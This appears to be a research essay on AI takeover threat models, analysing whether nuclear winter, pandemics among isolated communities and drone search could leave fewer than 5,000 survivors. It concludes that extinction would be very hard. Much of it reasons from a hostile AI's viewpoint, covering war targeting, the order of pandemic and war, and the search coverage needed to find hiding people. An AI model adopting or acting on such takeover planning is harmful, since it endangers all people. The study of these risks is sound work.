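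A preparatory war would destroy much of what these plans rely on. Richards assumes intact industry and an unharmed population. Rivers and colleagues leave out bomb damage, continued fighting, migration and hoarding, so they treat their survival percentages as upper limits. New foods might also arrive too late. In the Rivers model, Nigeria runs short of food in the first six months because its stores are small and its growing season is late.

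Losing industry would also reduce ordinary harvests. Jehn cites an estimate that a lack of fertiliser, pesticides and other supplies could cut production by up to 70 per cent, partly in addition to the effects of the cold. Still, he concludes that physics and current technology would allow humanity to grow or make enough food in a nuclear winter, and that the obstacles are trade, inequality and coordination. If he is right, the death toll would depend heavily on whether governments could still cooperate after fighting a nuclear war.

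### What the famine would do for an AI

Famine would help an AI most in the countries that stayed out of the war, because their air forces could still bomb its factories. Boyd and Wilson cite an early version of Xia's study, in which China loses 59 per cent of its calories with 27 million tonnes of soot and 97 per cent with 150 million. A government facing such losses might have little attention left for an AI. Hungry people would also be less able to fight off infection.

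The famine would take time, because the world stores roughly nine months' worth of food. Many countries could therefore keep their armies fed through the first year, when an AI's surviving bases would be most exposed. The smoke would also hurt the AI. In the worst case, Rivers and colleagues report, sunlight over the world's croplands falls by 85 per cent by the end of the second year. An AI that had planned to rely on salvaged solar panels would lose most of its power in many places. It would also lose electricians and engineers it might have hoped to put to work.

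Starving people and disarming them would also call for different targets. Warheads aimed at cities would make soot but leave missile silos intact, while warheads aimed at silos on the Great Plains would hit land with relatively little to burn. The war that best protected an AI from attack might therefore cause only a mild nuclear winter.

The famine would also affect who survived. Cities would suffer early because they need constant deliveries of food. In *No Place to Hide?*, a review of 152 documents on resilience to global catastrophes, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) warn that cities would quickly become death traps. People would have a better chance if they lived near farmland, the coast or a large store of grain, and had few neighbours to share the food with.

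Fishing could not make up for the lost harvests, according to Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), partly because fish stocks would suffer as well. Richards calculates that a normal year's catch would feed the United States for about three days. The same catch would provide a year's calories for nearly three million people, so fishing could keep many coastal villages alive even if it could not feed the whole country. An AI would find those villages much harder to deal with than a city.

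### Island refuges

Some countries might be able to feed their whole populations. Boyd and Wilson estimated that five of the 38 island nations they studied could still produce 2,200 calories per person per day with 150 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. They estimated that Australia could feed 85 million people besides its own population, and New Zealand about four million. They revised some of the figures before publication but kept their conclusions.

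New Zealand, for example, would do well because the sea around it would moderate the cold and because its dairy exports normally contain more than three times the calories its own population needs. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* gives a maximum cooling of about 5 °C there and crop losses of between 8 and 61 per cent, depending on the war. In the worst case, the average cooling over the world's croplands is about 16 °C.

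A country can feed itself more easily than it can keep its industry running. New Zealand imports refined fuel and many spare parts, and without them farmers might be unable to harvest food or move it to the towns. Boyd and Wilson think the country could fall back to something like eighteenth-century farming. Its people would then struggle to fight an AI with factories, but many of them would not depend on a power grid or computer network that the AI could attack.

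To kill the survivors in Australia, an AI would have to defeat or deceive an organised country that might by then have taken in millions of refugees, some of them skilled and wanting revenge. In their review, Jehn and colleagues find Australia resilient to a wider range of catastrophes than anywhere else, with large food exports, coal and gas, and several climate zones. It also has an army, and spent about $27 billion on defence in 2020. Australia's alliance with the United States could make it a target in the first war, but the AI could not count on it being attacked.

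### Whether hunger alone could kill everyone

Starvation tends to limit itself, because each death leaves more food for the survivors, until the supply is enough for everyone still alive. To leave fewer than 5,000 people, the food supply would have to fall below a millionth of what humanity needs. In the worst result from Rivers and colleagues' model, it falls to 15 per cent, which is 240,000 times what 5,000 people need.

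Even badly affected countries could still feed some people. In Boyd and Wilson's figures, the United States loses 98.9 per cent of its calories in the largest war. The remaining 1.1 per cent would still feed well over three million Americans at their present diet. Stored grain that could feed the whole country for 21 months could in theory feed one per cent of the population for 175 years, although most of it would spoil long before then.

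Food isn't divided so neatly in a real famine. Starving people might eat their seed grain and breeding animals, or kill each other over a warehouse, so fewer might survive than the land could support. Some would have food but no water. According to Jehn and colleagues' review, frost could damage most drinking-water systems north of 25 degrees latitude. These problems could make the famine much worse than the models suggest, but they are no reason to expect a farming district in Tasmania to starve if its harvests hold up and nobody attacks it.

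To starve the survivors, an AI would have to stop them from producing food, and this would become harder as it went on. Preventing trade and cooperation between states might be fairly easy after such a war, and large food factories would be few and hard to hide. But the world has hundreds of millions of farms, and people can also fish, keep goats or grow potatoes behind a house. An AI that could find and destroy all of these could also find the people who lived off them, so it would have little need to wait for them to starve.

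RAND's researchers concluded only that a *single* nuclear winter was unlikely to cause extinction, which does not rule out extinction after a second one. But the first war would have burned many of the cities whose fuel made the soot, and used up many of the warheads. Even an AI that controlled every remaining weapon would have difficulty starting fires on the same scale again, because there would be much less left to burn.

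Time would also favour the survivors. The worst nuclear winters in the models last 10 to 15 years, and harvests start to recover well before the end. An AI that began with 1,000 robots and doubled their number every 2.3 years would need about 23 years to reach a million, and by then most survivors would be growing food normally again. As the soot clears, though, a damaged ozone layer would let in more ultraviolet light, a lasting burden that could harm crops and livestock, according to *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026).

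### The people who would be left

The number of survivors depends on the war, the soot it produces and how people respond. The table applies the published estimates to a population of eight billion. Its last column shows how many successive 90 per cent cuts an AI would still have to make to reach 5,000 people.

| Case | Survivors, at most | Cuts still needed |
|---|---|---|
| War on cities without a nuclear winter | about 7 billion | 6.1 |
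| 47 million tonnes of soot, no trade | 5 billion | 6.0 |
| 150 million tonnes, no trade, strict rationing | 4.1 billion | 5.9 |
| 150 million tonnes, no trade, no adaptation | 1.2 billion | 5.4 |
| Everyone starves except in the five island nations | about 34 million | 3.8 |

None of these researchers predicts the extreme in the last row. For a large war between great powers, a few hundred million to five billion survivors seems a reasonable range. The lower end allows for the violence and lost industry that the models leave out.

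After a severe winter, most survivors would live in the tropics and the southern hemisphere. Besides the islands, Jehn and colleagues list South America and southern Africa among the better places, and no country in the southern hemisphere has nuclear weapons. But not all survivors would be remote. Xia's team found that India would keep about a third of its calories even in the worst case, which could feed more than 400 million people if the country had stayed out of the fighting. In Russia, Canada, northern China and much of the United States and Europe, the survivors would probably be small groups near grain stores, coasts or working shelters.

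These populations would have little contact with each other, because ships would lack fuel and sea ice could close important northern ports. A surviving Australian or Argentine state might still have roads, radio and a government that could warn its citizens about an AI and organise a defence. A group living beside a grain store in Saskatchewan might hear nothing from outside for years. It would get no warning, but the AI would have no messages or deliveries to trace to the group.

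## Pathogens among scattered survivors

Many takeover stories rely on disease for most of the killing because it can spread without an army. A nuclear war would make survivors more likely to catch infections from those around them and more likely to die of them. But it would also stop much of the travel that spreads infections between places, and an AI that wanted to kill everyone would have to reach everywhere people had survived.

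### Contact within groups and between them

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people to whom one infected person passes an infection. An epidemic grows while R is above 1 and dies out if it stays below 1. In the simplest model,

R = c × p × D

where c is the number of contacts an infected person has each day, p is the chance that a contact passes on the infection, and D is the number of days for which the person is infectious. With ten contacts a day, a 4 per cent chance and five days, R is 2. If people halve their contacts, R falls to 1, and any further cut ends the epidemic.

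The spread of a disease among scattered survivors also depends on Rc, the number of other communities that each infected community infects. Suppose 500 people live together and R among them is 2. The standard model predicts that about 80 per cent of them, or 400 people, will catch the disease. If one in ten of those 400 visits another community while infectious, and half of these visits start an outbreak, Rc is 400 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 20, and the disease spreads quickly across the country.

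If a war left so little fuel, and so much fear, that only one infected person in 1,000 made such a journey, Rc would fall to 0.2. Each infected community would then lead, on average, to 0.25 further outbreaks in total before the chain ended. Crowding within the refuge would raise Rc only slightly. If people there had twice as many contacts, R would be 4 and about 490 of the 500 would fall ill, but Rc would rise only to about 0.25.

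These numbers are invented and apply only to diseases that people catch from each other. They illustrate why a war could make local outbreaks worse and still prevent a pandemic. In this example, the disease could keep spreading only if more than one infected person in 200 travelled.

### Hunger, crowding and lost medicine

Hunger would probably do more than anything else to make infections deadly. Greer and Rifkin (1986), in *The Immunological Impact of Nuclear Warfare*, reviewed evidence that radiation, ultraviolet light, burns, stress and malnutrition all weaken T lymphocytes, white blood cells the body needs to fight many infections. Where malnutrition is common, many people die of infections that are only minor in the well fed. Greer and Rifkin expected epidemics in the months and years after an attack.

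They were writing about wars of 5,000 to 10,000 megatons. The usable weapons of 2026 add up to roughly 2,000 megatons, counting the Hiroshima bomb as 15 kilotons. Radiation would therefore probably weaken fewer survivors than they feared, but famine could still weaken billions.

Much of the medical research is equally old. WHO's *Effects of Nuclear War on Health and Health Services* (1987) is still one of the fullest accounts. WHO has published nothing similar since 1993, according to Peace and Health Blog's *we need to end nuclear weapons before they end us* (2025), although its member states voted in 2025 for new reports.

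The 1987 report's estimates of hospital and staff losses are easier to trust than its predictions about society, because they depend mainly on where hospitals are. The Hiroshima bomb killed or injured 93 per cent of the city's nurses. WHO cites an estimate that a one-megaton explosion over Boston would destroy 38 of the city's 48 acute hospitals and leave about 2,100 beds for 735,000 injured people. More recently, *Vulnerability of populations and the urban health care systems* estimated that a 550-kiloton explosion in any of four American cities would destroy 50 to 56 per cent of the hospital beds within 20 miles.

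An AI might gain more from the loss of laboratories than from the loss of hospitals, which could do little against a disease that killed nearly everyone it infected. Doctors without laboratories might mistake a new disease for one of the many infections that follow any disaster. *The impact of conflict on infectious disease*, a systematic review, found that even in ordinary wars, epidemics are detected late because disease surveillance has broken down, and vaccines run short because nobody can deliver them. Syria had eliminated measles in 1999 but had more than 30,000 cases after its civil war began, according to *Conflicts in Gaza and around the world create a perfect storm*. Yemen's war led to the largest cholera outbreak in modern history.

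A nuclear war would also make a new vaccine much less likely. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Singapore began mass vaccination in January 2021, about a year after the disease appeared, and Taiwan developed its own vaccine. Both had working laboratories, factories, refrigerators and ports. After a large nuclear war, a country such as Australia might still have scientists who knew how to make a vaccine but lack supplies it used to import.

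Crowding would raise R inside shelters and refugee camps. WHO expected outbreaks of diarrhoea and respiratory disease among people who had to share shelters with the injured, the dying and the dead. Summers, Wilson and colleagues (2010) found that crowding and poor ventilation increased the risk of death during a 1918 influenza outbreak on a New Zealand troop ship (*Mortality Risk Factors for Pandemic Influenza on New Zealand Troop Ship, 1918*).

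Crowded shelters do not always produce large epidemics. After the Japanese earthquake and tsunami of 2011, evacuees had little water for washing their hands, yet *The Great East Japan Earthquake Disaster*, a review of the published reports, found only one influenza outbreak up to September 2012. It suggests that daily checks for new outbreaks may have helped. *Respiratory Infections Following Earthquake-Induced Tsunamis*, however, cites several reports of influenza among evacuees and a rise in pneumonia in overcrowded shelters. The risk of pneumonia fell after May 2011, when many evacuees had left and supplies of food and medicine had recovered. Japan could resupply the shelters because most of the country was undamaged, but after a general nuclear war many shelters would receive no supplies.

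Isolated survivors would also get no warning of an epidemic. In 1918 Australia knew that New Zealand and South Africa had severe epidemics, so it quarantined ships from both for seven days even if nobody on board was ill. A village without a working radio could not know which visitors came from infected places. The villagers might take in a sick stranger because they had not heard about the disease.

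### The end of travel

WHO expected survivors to split into separate groups with a "defensive and competitive" outlook, because transport and communications would fail and food would be scarce. A village that turned every stranger away to protect its food would also keep out infection, even without the warning.

Hostility would not stop all contact. Hungry groups might raid each other, prisoners or stolen blankets could carry disease, and families would take in relatives. In the first weeks, travel might even increase in some regions as millions of people left ruined cities and gathered wherever they heard there was food. The isolation would come later, when the fuel had run out and the refugees had settled or died.

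Over longer distances, the end of air travel would matter most. *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories* reports that by 2009 commercial airlines could reach every Pacific island country and territory except Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands, so most of them could no longer impose a quarantine in time. A nuclear war could make these islands as hard to reach as they were a century ago, or harder. According to *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures*, quarantine was easier in 1918 because ships were often at sea so long that an infection on board ran its course before they arrived.

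Disease would travel less easily after a nuclear war than it did during the First World War, because a nuclear war would destroy ports and refineries, and the famine would leave few people fit to travel far. The 1918 pandemic infected about a third of humanity and killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people. *How effective were Australian Quarantine Stations in mitigating transmission aboard ships* attributes much of its spread to troop ships, ports and railways. The First World War moved millions of people around the world and left most of the world's transport working.

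### Places that kept a pandemic out

RAND's researchers judged that communities that isolate themselves would be the main limit on a pandemic started by an AI. History gives good reason to think some would succeed in doing so.

McLeod, Baker and colleagues (2008), in *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic*, found records of border control for 11 South Pacific jurisdictions. They called a quarantine strict if officials watched all passengers and crew for at least a day before letting anyone ashore. The four places that met this definition (American Samoa, mainland Australia, Tasmania and New Caledonia) kept watch for five or seven days, and all four delayed the disease or kept it out while the quarantine lasted.

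| Jurisdiction | Border control | Influenza deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Strict | 0 |
| Tasmania | Strict | 0.81 |
| Mainland Australia | Strict | 2.4 |
| New Zealand | Nothing systematic | 7.4 |
| Fiji | Partial | 52 |
| Tahiti | Partial | 190 |
| Western Samoa | None | 220 |

The two Samoas are the clearest comparison because they are neighbours. Western Samoa lost between 19 and 22 per cent of its people, the highest death rate recorded for any country or territory in the pandemic. Shortages of food and medical help added to the deaths. American Samoa, with about 8,000 people, recorded no influenza deaths, even after the disease arrived in 1920.

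Quarantine cannot explain all the differences in the table. New Zealand had no systematic border control but lost a far smaller share of its people than Fiji, which had some. McLeod and colleagues suggest that poverty, crowding and prior immunity may have mattered, and that the virus may have become milder by the time it reached the places that had delayed it. Epidemics in an AI's second stage might not become milder with time, because the AI could start a new one after people had opened their borders.

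Most countries that quarantined ships to keep influenza out in 1918 failed. Some acted after the virus had arrived, and others let in infected people who did not yet have symptoms, according to *Back to the Future*, a review of the pandemic's lessons. Fiji and Tahiti had a policy of letting passengers who seemed healthy go straight ashore. But small places elsewhere succeeded. *Quarantine for pandemic influenza control at the borders of small island nations* gives the examples of Yerba Buena, an island off San Francisco, and parts of Iceland. The remote Lau and Yasawa islands of Fiji had no reported cases between 1918 and 1922, although the quarantine around Fiji as a whole failed.

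Covid-19 provides a larger and more recent test. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier trends, in 193 jurisdictions in 2020 and 2021. After adjustment for age, islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people and other places had 194.3. The five jurisdictions whose governments had explicitly tried to exclude or eliminate the virus (Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan) averaged 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 than expected, while the rest averaged 166.5 more.

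China is also on the list, so a country with long land borders could do this too, at least for two years and with very strict controls. Boyd and colleagues found, though, that islands that kept their borders closed for longer had fewer excess deaths, and found no such relationship elsewhere. The relationship among islands weakened when the researchers adjusted for corruption, so part of the benefit may have come from good government. The virus repeatedly escaped from quarantine hotels in Australia and New Zealand, and both countries needed mass testing, contact tracing and lockdowns to stop the resulting outbreaks.

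A surviving Australian government might still manage that kind of response. A fishing village could not, but it would have fewer visitors to watch. If a disease far deadlier than Covid-19 got in even once, it could be fatal to either. But people would have much stronger reasons to keep strangers out than they did in 2020, and they would face no pressure to reopen for tourism.

The historical record is seriously limited as evidence of how well isolation would protect survivors from an AI. In 1918 and 2020, travellers carried disease to new places by accident. Closing a port stops that kind of spread, but it would offer much less protection against an enemy that was looking for each remaining community and could reach it without a human traveller.

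### Ten thousand communities

An AI could miss very few communities and still fail to cause extinction. Suppose the survivors live in 10,000 communities of 500 people, five million in all, and the disease kills everyone in each community it reaches. Suppose also that it misses each one with a probability of only 0.001. The expected number of missed communities is

10,000 × 0.001 = 10

Suppose the survivors live in 10,000 communities of about 500 people each, and a disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing any given community. On average it would miss ten communities, which have about 5,000 people in total, roughly the number below which the forecasting tournament counted humanity as extinct. If the misses are independent, the chance that the disease reaches every community is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. To have an even chance of reaching them all, the AI would have to cut the probability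 of missing each one to about 1 in 14,000.

This example favors the AI in several ways. If one person in 100 survived in the communities that the disease reached, they would add about 50,000 survivors, ten times as many as in the missed communities. The war and famine would also probably leave far more than five million people alive. If 800 million people were living in groups of 500, there would be 1.6 million groups, and a miss probability of 0.001 would spare 1,600 of them, containing 800,000 people.

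The assumption that misses are independent is also unrealistic. Communities on the same island would all escape if no ship came, and villages that traded with each other would tend to catch the disease together. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 communities belong to one country with a closed border. If the border holds, the disease misses all 1,000, and if it fails, the disease reaches everyone. The table compares this with the independent case.

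| How misses happen | Average number missed | Chance that none are missed | Typical survivors otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, each with probability 0.001 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 | About 5,000 |
| Together, if a border holds (1 per cent chance) | 10 | 99 per cent | 500,000 |
| Together, if a border holds (50 per cent chance) | 500 | 50 per cent | 500,000 |

For the same average of ten missed communities, total extinction is far more likely if the communities' fates are correlated, because the misses are then concentrated in a few lucky outcomes. Correlation also means that when anyone survives, a whole society does. The average number of survivors is therefore a poor guide to the risk of extinction unless we also know what the survivors have in common.

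The bottom row is probably more realistic than the middle one, though the real world would have many such refuges rather than one. American Samoa and the Lau and Yasawa islands kept out a very contagious disease, so a 1 per cent chance of doing the same seems too low for a well-defended island. If ten independent refuges each had an even chance of staying closed, the chance that all ten failed would be about 1 in 1,000. But refuges could share a weakness. If ten islands depended on the same supply ship, one infected crew might infect them all.

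### Disease before the war

RAND and Turchin both describe the opposite order, in which a pandemic comes first and nuclear weapons destroy places where people have survived it. The disease would then start spreading through crowded cities and on daily flights between continents, before people were living in small groups wary of outsiders. Many would be infected before they knew there was a disease to avoid.

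If the AI released a disease without a war first, everyone who could oppose it would start at full strength. Laboratories could identify the disease, governments could close borders and warn each other, and factories could start making vaccines. Armed forces could also look for whoever was responsible, which is why Clymer's fictional AI, U3, aims to have the great powers fight each other before it uses disease.

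U3 may have been lucky that its nuclear war did not happen. Much of the world's transport is still working when the disease begins, and doctors soon find patients in 30 major cities. Governments order lockdowns too late. A nuclear war would have given U3's factories better protection, but it would also have emptied many of those cities and grounded aircraft. Clymer doesn't discuss this drawback.

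Nuclear war would therefore be poor preparation for a pandemic. A war that exhausted armies but left travel intact, much like the one in his story, would be better. Nuclear war would help more if the AI needed the disease only to weaken large surviving states such as India or Australia, where people would still live close together and travel, than if it needed the disease to kill everyone.

Starting with disease would not solve the problem of isolated communities either. The 240 million survivors in Clymer's story live alone or in small groups, and many have found ways to filter their air. If they lived in groups of 500, there would be 480,000 groups. If each warhead destroyed one group, all the world's warheads would destroy about 2.5 per cent of them. Nuclear weapons could finish off a few large refuges after a pandemic, but most survivors would be in places too small and too numerous to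 bomb.

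## Finding survivors with drones and other machines

Disease and bombs would miss people in small, isolated groups, so an AI that wanted everyone dead would have to send machines after them. Takeover stories describe this stage briefly, and *AI 2027* gives it half a sentence. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected it to be much harder than those stories suggest. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant who wrote that killing all but 5,000 people would be "incredibly difficult", and that this was perhaps the tournament's most common argument against extinction by AI. Large populations already live in remote and harsh places.

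The difficulty depends on how easily machines could find people, and on whether the AI could keep enough machines working in the meantime.

### Shulman's case against insurgency

In his interview with Carl Shulman, Patel raised Vietnam and Afghanistan as evidence that better technology does not always decide a war. The Taliban fought the United States with rifles five or six decades old, and the Vietcong came from a much poorer society than the United States. Both won despite losing more people than the Americans did.

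Shulman replied that American forces in both wars could destroy any fixed position and kill anywhere, but failed to suppress local, person-to-person violence because of ethical, legal and reputational constraints. An AI would have no such constraints, and he thinks it would be overwhelmingly strong at surveillance. Watching a whole population takes enormous labour, which AI could supply. Billions of smartphones already carry cameras and microphones, which he thinks are enough to monitor every human alive. The AI would notice a rebellion at once, and it could use satellites and other sensors to track down anyone without a phone. Shulman concludes that "insurgency is not the way to avoid an AI takeover" and that people would have to stop it much earlier.

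Patel added that conquerors usually spare a population because the people are much of what makes the territory valuable. An AI that had no use for human workers would lack that reason to spare people.

Vietnam and Afghanistan are therefore weak evidence that people could hold out against an AI trying to kill everyone, since it would not have to govern anyone. But restraint was only part of what held the Americans back. They often could not find the people they were fighting, even though they dropped more bombs on Indochina than they had in all of the Second World War and sprayed forests with herbicide to remove cover.

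### Surveillance after a nuclear war

Shulman's reply assumes an occupation in which the government has surrendered, the AI already controls the territory and the sky, and phones still work. A nuclear war beforehand would destroy much of the phone network. In the countries that fought, most phones and masts would be useless within days for lack of power. Most satellites that photograph the ground fly in low orbits, where a single nuclear explosion in space could disable nearly all of them. The AI would also lose many of the data centres it needed to interpret recordings from the remaining cameras.

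Prewar records would help less than they might seem to, because an AI with the address of nearly everyone in Ohio might still not know where they had gone when the food ran out.

Shulman's surveillance argument also fits badly with his scenario of an AI that sacrifices everything outside an industrial seed, because the more damage the AI did outside the seed, the less of the world it could watch.

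The network might survive in countries that stayed out of the war. Australians would be easier to watch than villagers in the ruins of Russia, as long as Australia's power stations kept running, but their government could tell them to switch off their phones. In the ruined countries, people without electricity would need fires for cooking and warmth, and a fire is easier to notice when everything around it is dark. An AI could build new sensors to look for such signs if it had the factories.

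### The random-search formula

Without a working network, the AI would have to search for survivors on the ground. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) traces the mathematics of searching to a US Navy research group that sought efficient ways to detect enemy submarines during the Second World War. The US Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* describes the simplest case, in which a searcher moves randomly over an area A and notices everything within a strip of width W.

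Divide the searcher's path, of total length L, into n short pieces. The chance that one piece misses a particular person is 1 − WL/(nA). If the pieces are independent, the chance that all of them miss is this number multiplied by itself n times, which approaches e^(−WL/A) as n grows. The quantity WL/A is the number of times over that the searcher has covered the ground. Call it z. Then

share of people missed = e^(−z)

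Covering the ground once at random misses 37 per cent of people, because the searcher crosses some places twice and others not at all. Covering it once along evenly spaced parallel tracks misses 21 per cent, under the model of human eyesight that rescue planners have long used. A perfect sensor on perfect tracks would miss nobody who stayed still. But the Coast Guard notes that randomness returns when the people being sought move, so the random-search formula is a reasonable guide for survivors who move around.

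To cut five million survivors to 5,000, the AI could miss only one person in 1,000. If its machines searched at random and noticed everyone they passed over, z, the average number of passes over each place, would have to be ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If they had only a one in ten chance of noticing someone on each pass, the share missed would be e^(−0.1z), and z would have to be about 69. Spacing the passes evenly would lower that only to about 66.

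| Survivors at the start | Coverages needed if every pass finds people | If one pass in ten does | If one pass in 100 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6.9 | 69 | 690 |
| 240 million | 10.8 | 108 | 1,080 |
| 800 million | 12 | 120 | 1,200 |

*Coverages needed to leave 5,000 people.*

If 160 times as many people survived, the AI would have to do less than twice as much searching, though it would need many more weapons. It would have to do ten times as much searching if each person were ten times harder to notice.

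### Why hiding matters more than area

A larger area also takes proportionally longer to search, but the Earth has only about 135 million square kilometres of land outside Antarctica. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI has 10,000 machines, each of which can watch a strip one kilometre wide and travel 500 kilometres a day. Together they would cover this land once in 27 days. If every pass found people, the machines could cut five million survivors to 5,000 in about six months. If only one pass in ten found people, they would need five years, and if one in 100 did, 51 years.

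If the survivors were confined to a country the size of Australia, the search would take about one-eighteenth as long. Good hiding places could more than cancel that saving, because the chance of spotting someone from above can fall almost to zero in a cave, a cellar or dense forest. The Coast Guard found that its standard eyesight model generally overestimated how well lookouts could spot small objects or see in poor conditions. Machines with better sensors would do better than human lookouts, but they would be searching for people who were trying not to be found.

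Survivors would also have children. With 1,000 machines instead of 10,000, the AI would cover the land about 1.35 times a year. If each pass had a 1 in 100 chance of finding a given survivor, the AI would find roughly 1.3 per cent of them each year. A population that would otherwise grow at 2 per cent a year would still increase.

A small minority who hid well could frustrate the search even if everyone else was easy to find. Suppose that the machines notice 1 per cent of the five million, or 50,000 people, on only one pass in ten, but notice everyone else whenever they pass over them. After 6.9 coverages, about 5,000 of the visible people would remain, along with 25,000 of the hidden ones. It would take about 23 coverages to bring the total down to 5,000, nearly all of them hidden. If the machines noticed the hidden people on only one pass in 100, reaching that total would take about 230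 coverages. People might also learn to hide as the hunt went on, at least where news of it could travel.

The formula also assumes that targets are spread out independently. Landcare Research, a New Zealand institute that has applied search theory to hunting, points out that social animals cluster. People do too, which would partly help the AI. A machine that found one member of a village would usually have found the whole village, and a village makes more smoke and noise than a lone person. The best-hidden survivors would probably live in very small groups, which would also be the least likely to last for generations.

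An AI would have difficulty knowing when it had found every survivor. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a family is hidden in a valley. If it searches the valley once, with a one in ten chance of noticing them if they are there, and finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 47 per cent. Landcare Research uses the same calculations to judge how much hunters must search without finding anything before they can be confident that they have eradicated an animal population.

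### People who stayed hidden

Some people have hidden for decades in very small areas. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese officer, held out on the Philippine island of Lubang until 1974, 29 years after Japan surrendered. The islanders knew he was there because he and his companions stole food and shot at people, and search parties repeatedly looked for them. Another Japanese soldier, Shoichi Yokoi, hid on Guam until 1972, although the island had large American bases and tens of thousands of inhabitants. Two local men came across him by chance.

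Neither case proves that people could hide from an AI. The search parties on Lubang wanted to bring Onoda home alive and had no drones. Even so, two of his three companions died in shoot-outs and the other surrendered.

In a more recent search, the United States had far better technology but still took nearly ten years after the attacks of September 2001 to find Osama bin Laden. He spent about half of that time in a large house in a Pakistani garrison town, without a telephone or internet connection. This suggests that people who stay off the network are hard to trace. But the Americans had to find one man among millions, whereas an AI that wanted everyone dead would not need to identify the people it found.

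Food is a serious problem for anyone who hides for long. Onoda stole food from farmers, but a survivor could do that only if there were farmers left. The Lykovs, a religious family who fled into the Siberian forest in 1936, grew their own food and met no outsiders for more than 40 years. In 1961, snow in June ruined their garden, and the mother starved to death. In 1978, a helicopter crew spotted the garden. A nuclear winter would make such gardens fail more often, and a group living on stored grain could stay hidden only until the grain ran out.

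Whole peoples also live without regular outside contact. Brazil's agency for Indigenous peoples has records of more than a hundred isolated groups and has confirmed fewer than 30 of them. Such groups have fed themselves and raised children for generations without phones, fuel or factories. A nuclear war would not cut them off from anything they needed, although the cold might drive away their game. But some of their locations are known. Aircraft have photographed several of their villages, and the Sentinelese live on a well-known island in the Indian Ocean. These groups' safety has depended partly on governments that keep outsiders away.

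### Drones by late 2026

By late 2026, the war in Ukraine had made drones numerous and increasingly autonomous, but people still decided where they should look. In July, President Zelensky said that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aimed for 20 million, as Struck-Feshchenko (2026) reported in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*. Ten million a year would be two for each of five million survivors, but most of these drones could not cross a country. Ukraine was making about 300 long-range drones a day in August and planned to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). At 300 a day, long-range drones were about 1 per cent of Ukraine's total drone production.

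AI has spread fastest in the last part of a drone's flight, where it lets the drone reach its target after jamming has cut the link to its operator. The website Trench Art reports that this use of AI became large-scale in short-range attack drones in 2025 and in medium-range ones in 2026. *KI am Schlachtfeld* (Fuchs, November 2026) reported that both sides' drones were increasingly flying with the help of AI. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones is plausible within a few years, but says it has not arrived yet.

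In some early cases, drones have selected the people they killed. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Operators had sent it towards a particular place, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), although Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) calls it autonomous without qualification. A Ukrainian drone developer says that ten drones found and killed Russian soldiers without human approval in a test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Kyiv has not confirmed this and officially has no such weapons, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Chasiv Yar was a heavily contested town, where soldiers were much easier to find than a few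 families would be in an empty province.

Some obstacles that slow human armies would not matter to an AI. A Ukrainian company makes remotely controlled guns that can detect and track people, but it has left out automatic firing. It fears that AI might confuse Ukrainian soldiers with Russians in similar uniforms, according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. An AI that wanted to kill everyone would not need to tell the two sides apart, unless it had human workers of its own to protect.

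An AI could also replace human operators. Ukrainian ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, and robots and drones captured a Russian position without any infantry. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* warns that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous". The difference might matter little to an AI with a working radio link and enough computing power, because it could control the robots itself. After a nuclear war, radio links and computing power might be scarce outside the AI's bases, and the machines would then have to search on their own.

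### Defences and supplies

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doubts that the final hunt would be as easy as *AI 2027* suggests. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He concedes that his arguments about stopping disease don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones, but he thinks such drones could not produce a sudden, clean victory and that it is easier to see how people could defend themselves against them. He wants local authorities to run their own physical security, including drone defence, so that no single AI could take control of all of it.

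Buterin's argument relies on advanced industry and on other capable AIs working for people, and a nuclear war could deprive most survivors of both. A village that had gone back to farming by hand could not make sensors or interceptors. The war would therefore make survivors harder to find but less able to fight off any machines that found them. Australia or another large surviving state might still shoot down drones and attack the places they came from.

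The AI's machines would need bases where they could recharge or refuel and where people or other machines could repair them. Attack drones that explode on impact would need constant replacement. The armies in Ukraine have factories, workshops and soldiers close to the front, and foreign suppliers beyond it. Even Russia's experimental drone depended on a small American computer, which Ruberry says is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets. An AI would have to set up bases across several continents, and survivors could watch, avoid or sabotage them.

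The machines would need the same upkeep even as the number of survivors fell. If 10,000 machines covered the land every 27 days and noticed one in ten of the people they passed, they would find about 480,000 of five million people in the first round. Once 5,000 people were left, a round would use the same energy and spare parts to find about 480.

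## Whether every survivor has to be killed

An AI would have reason to finish such a costly hunt only if its goals required every survivor to be dead.

### Safety, control and extinction

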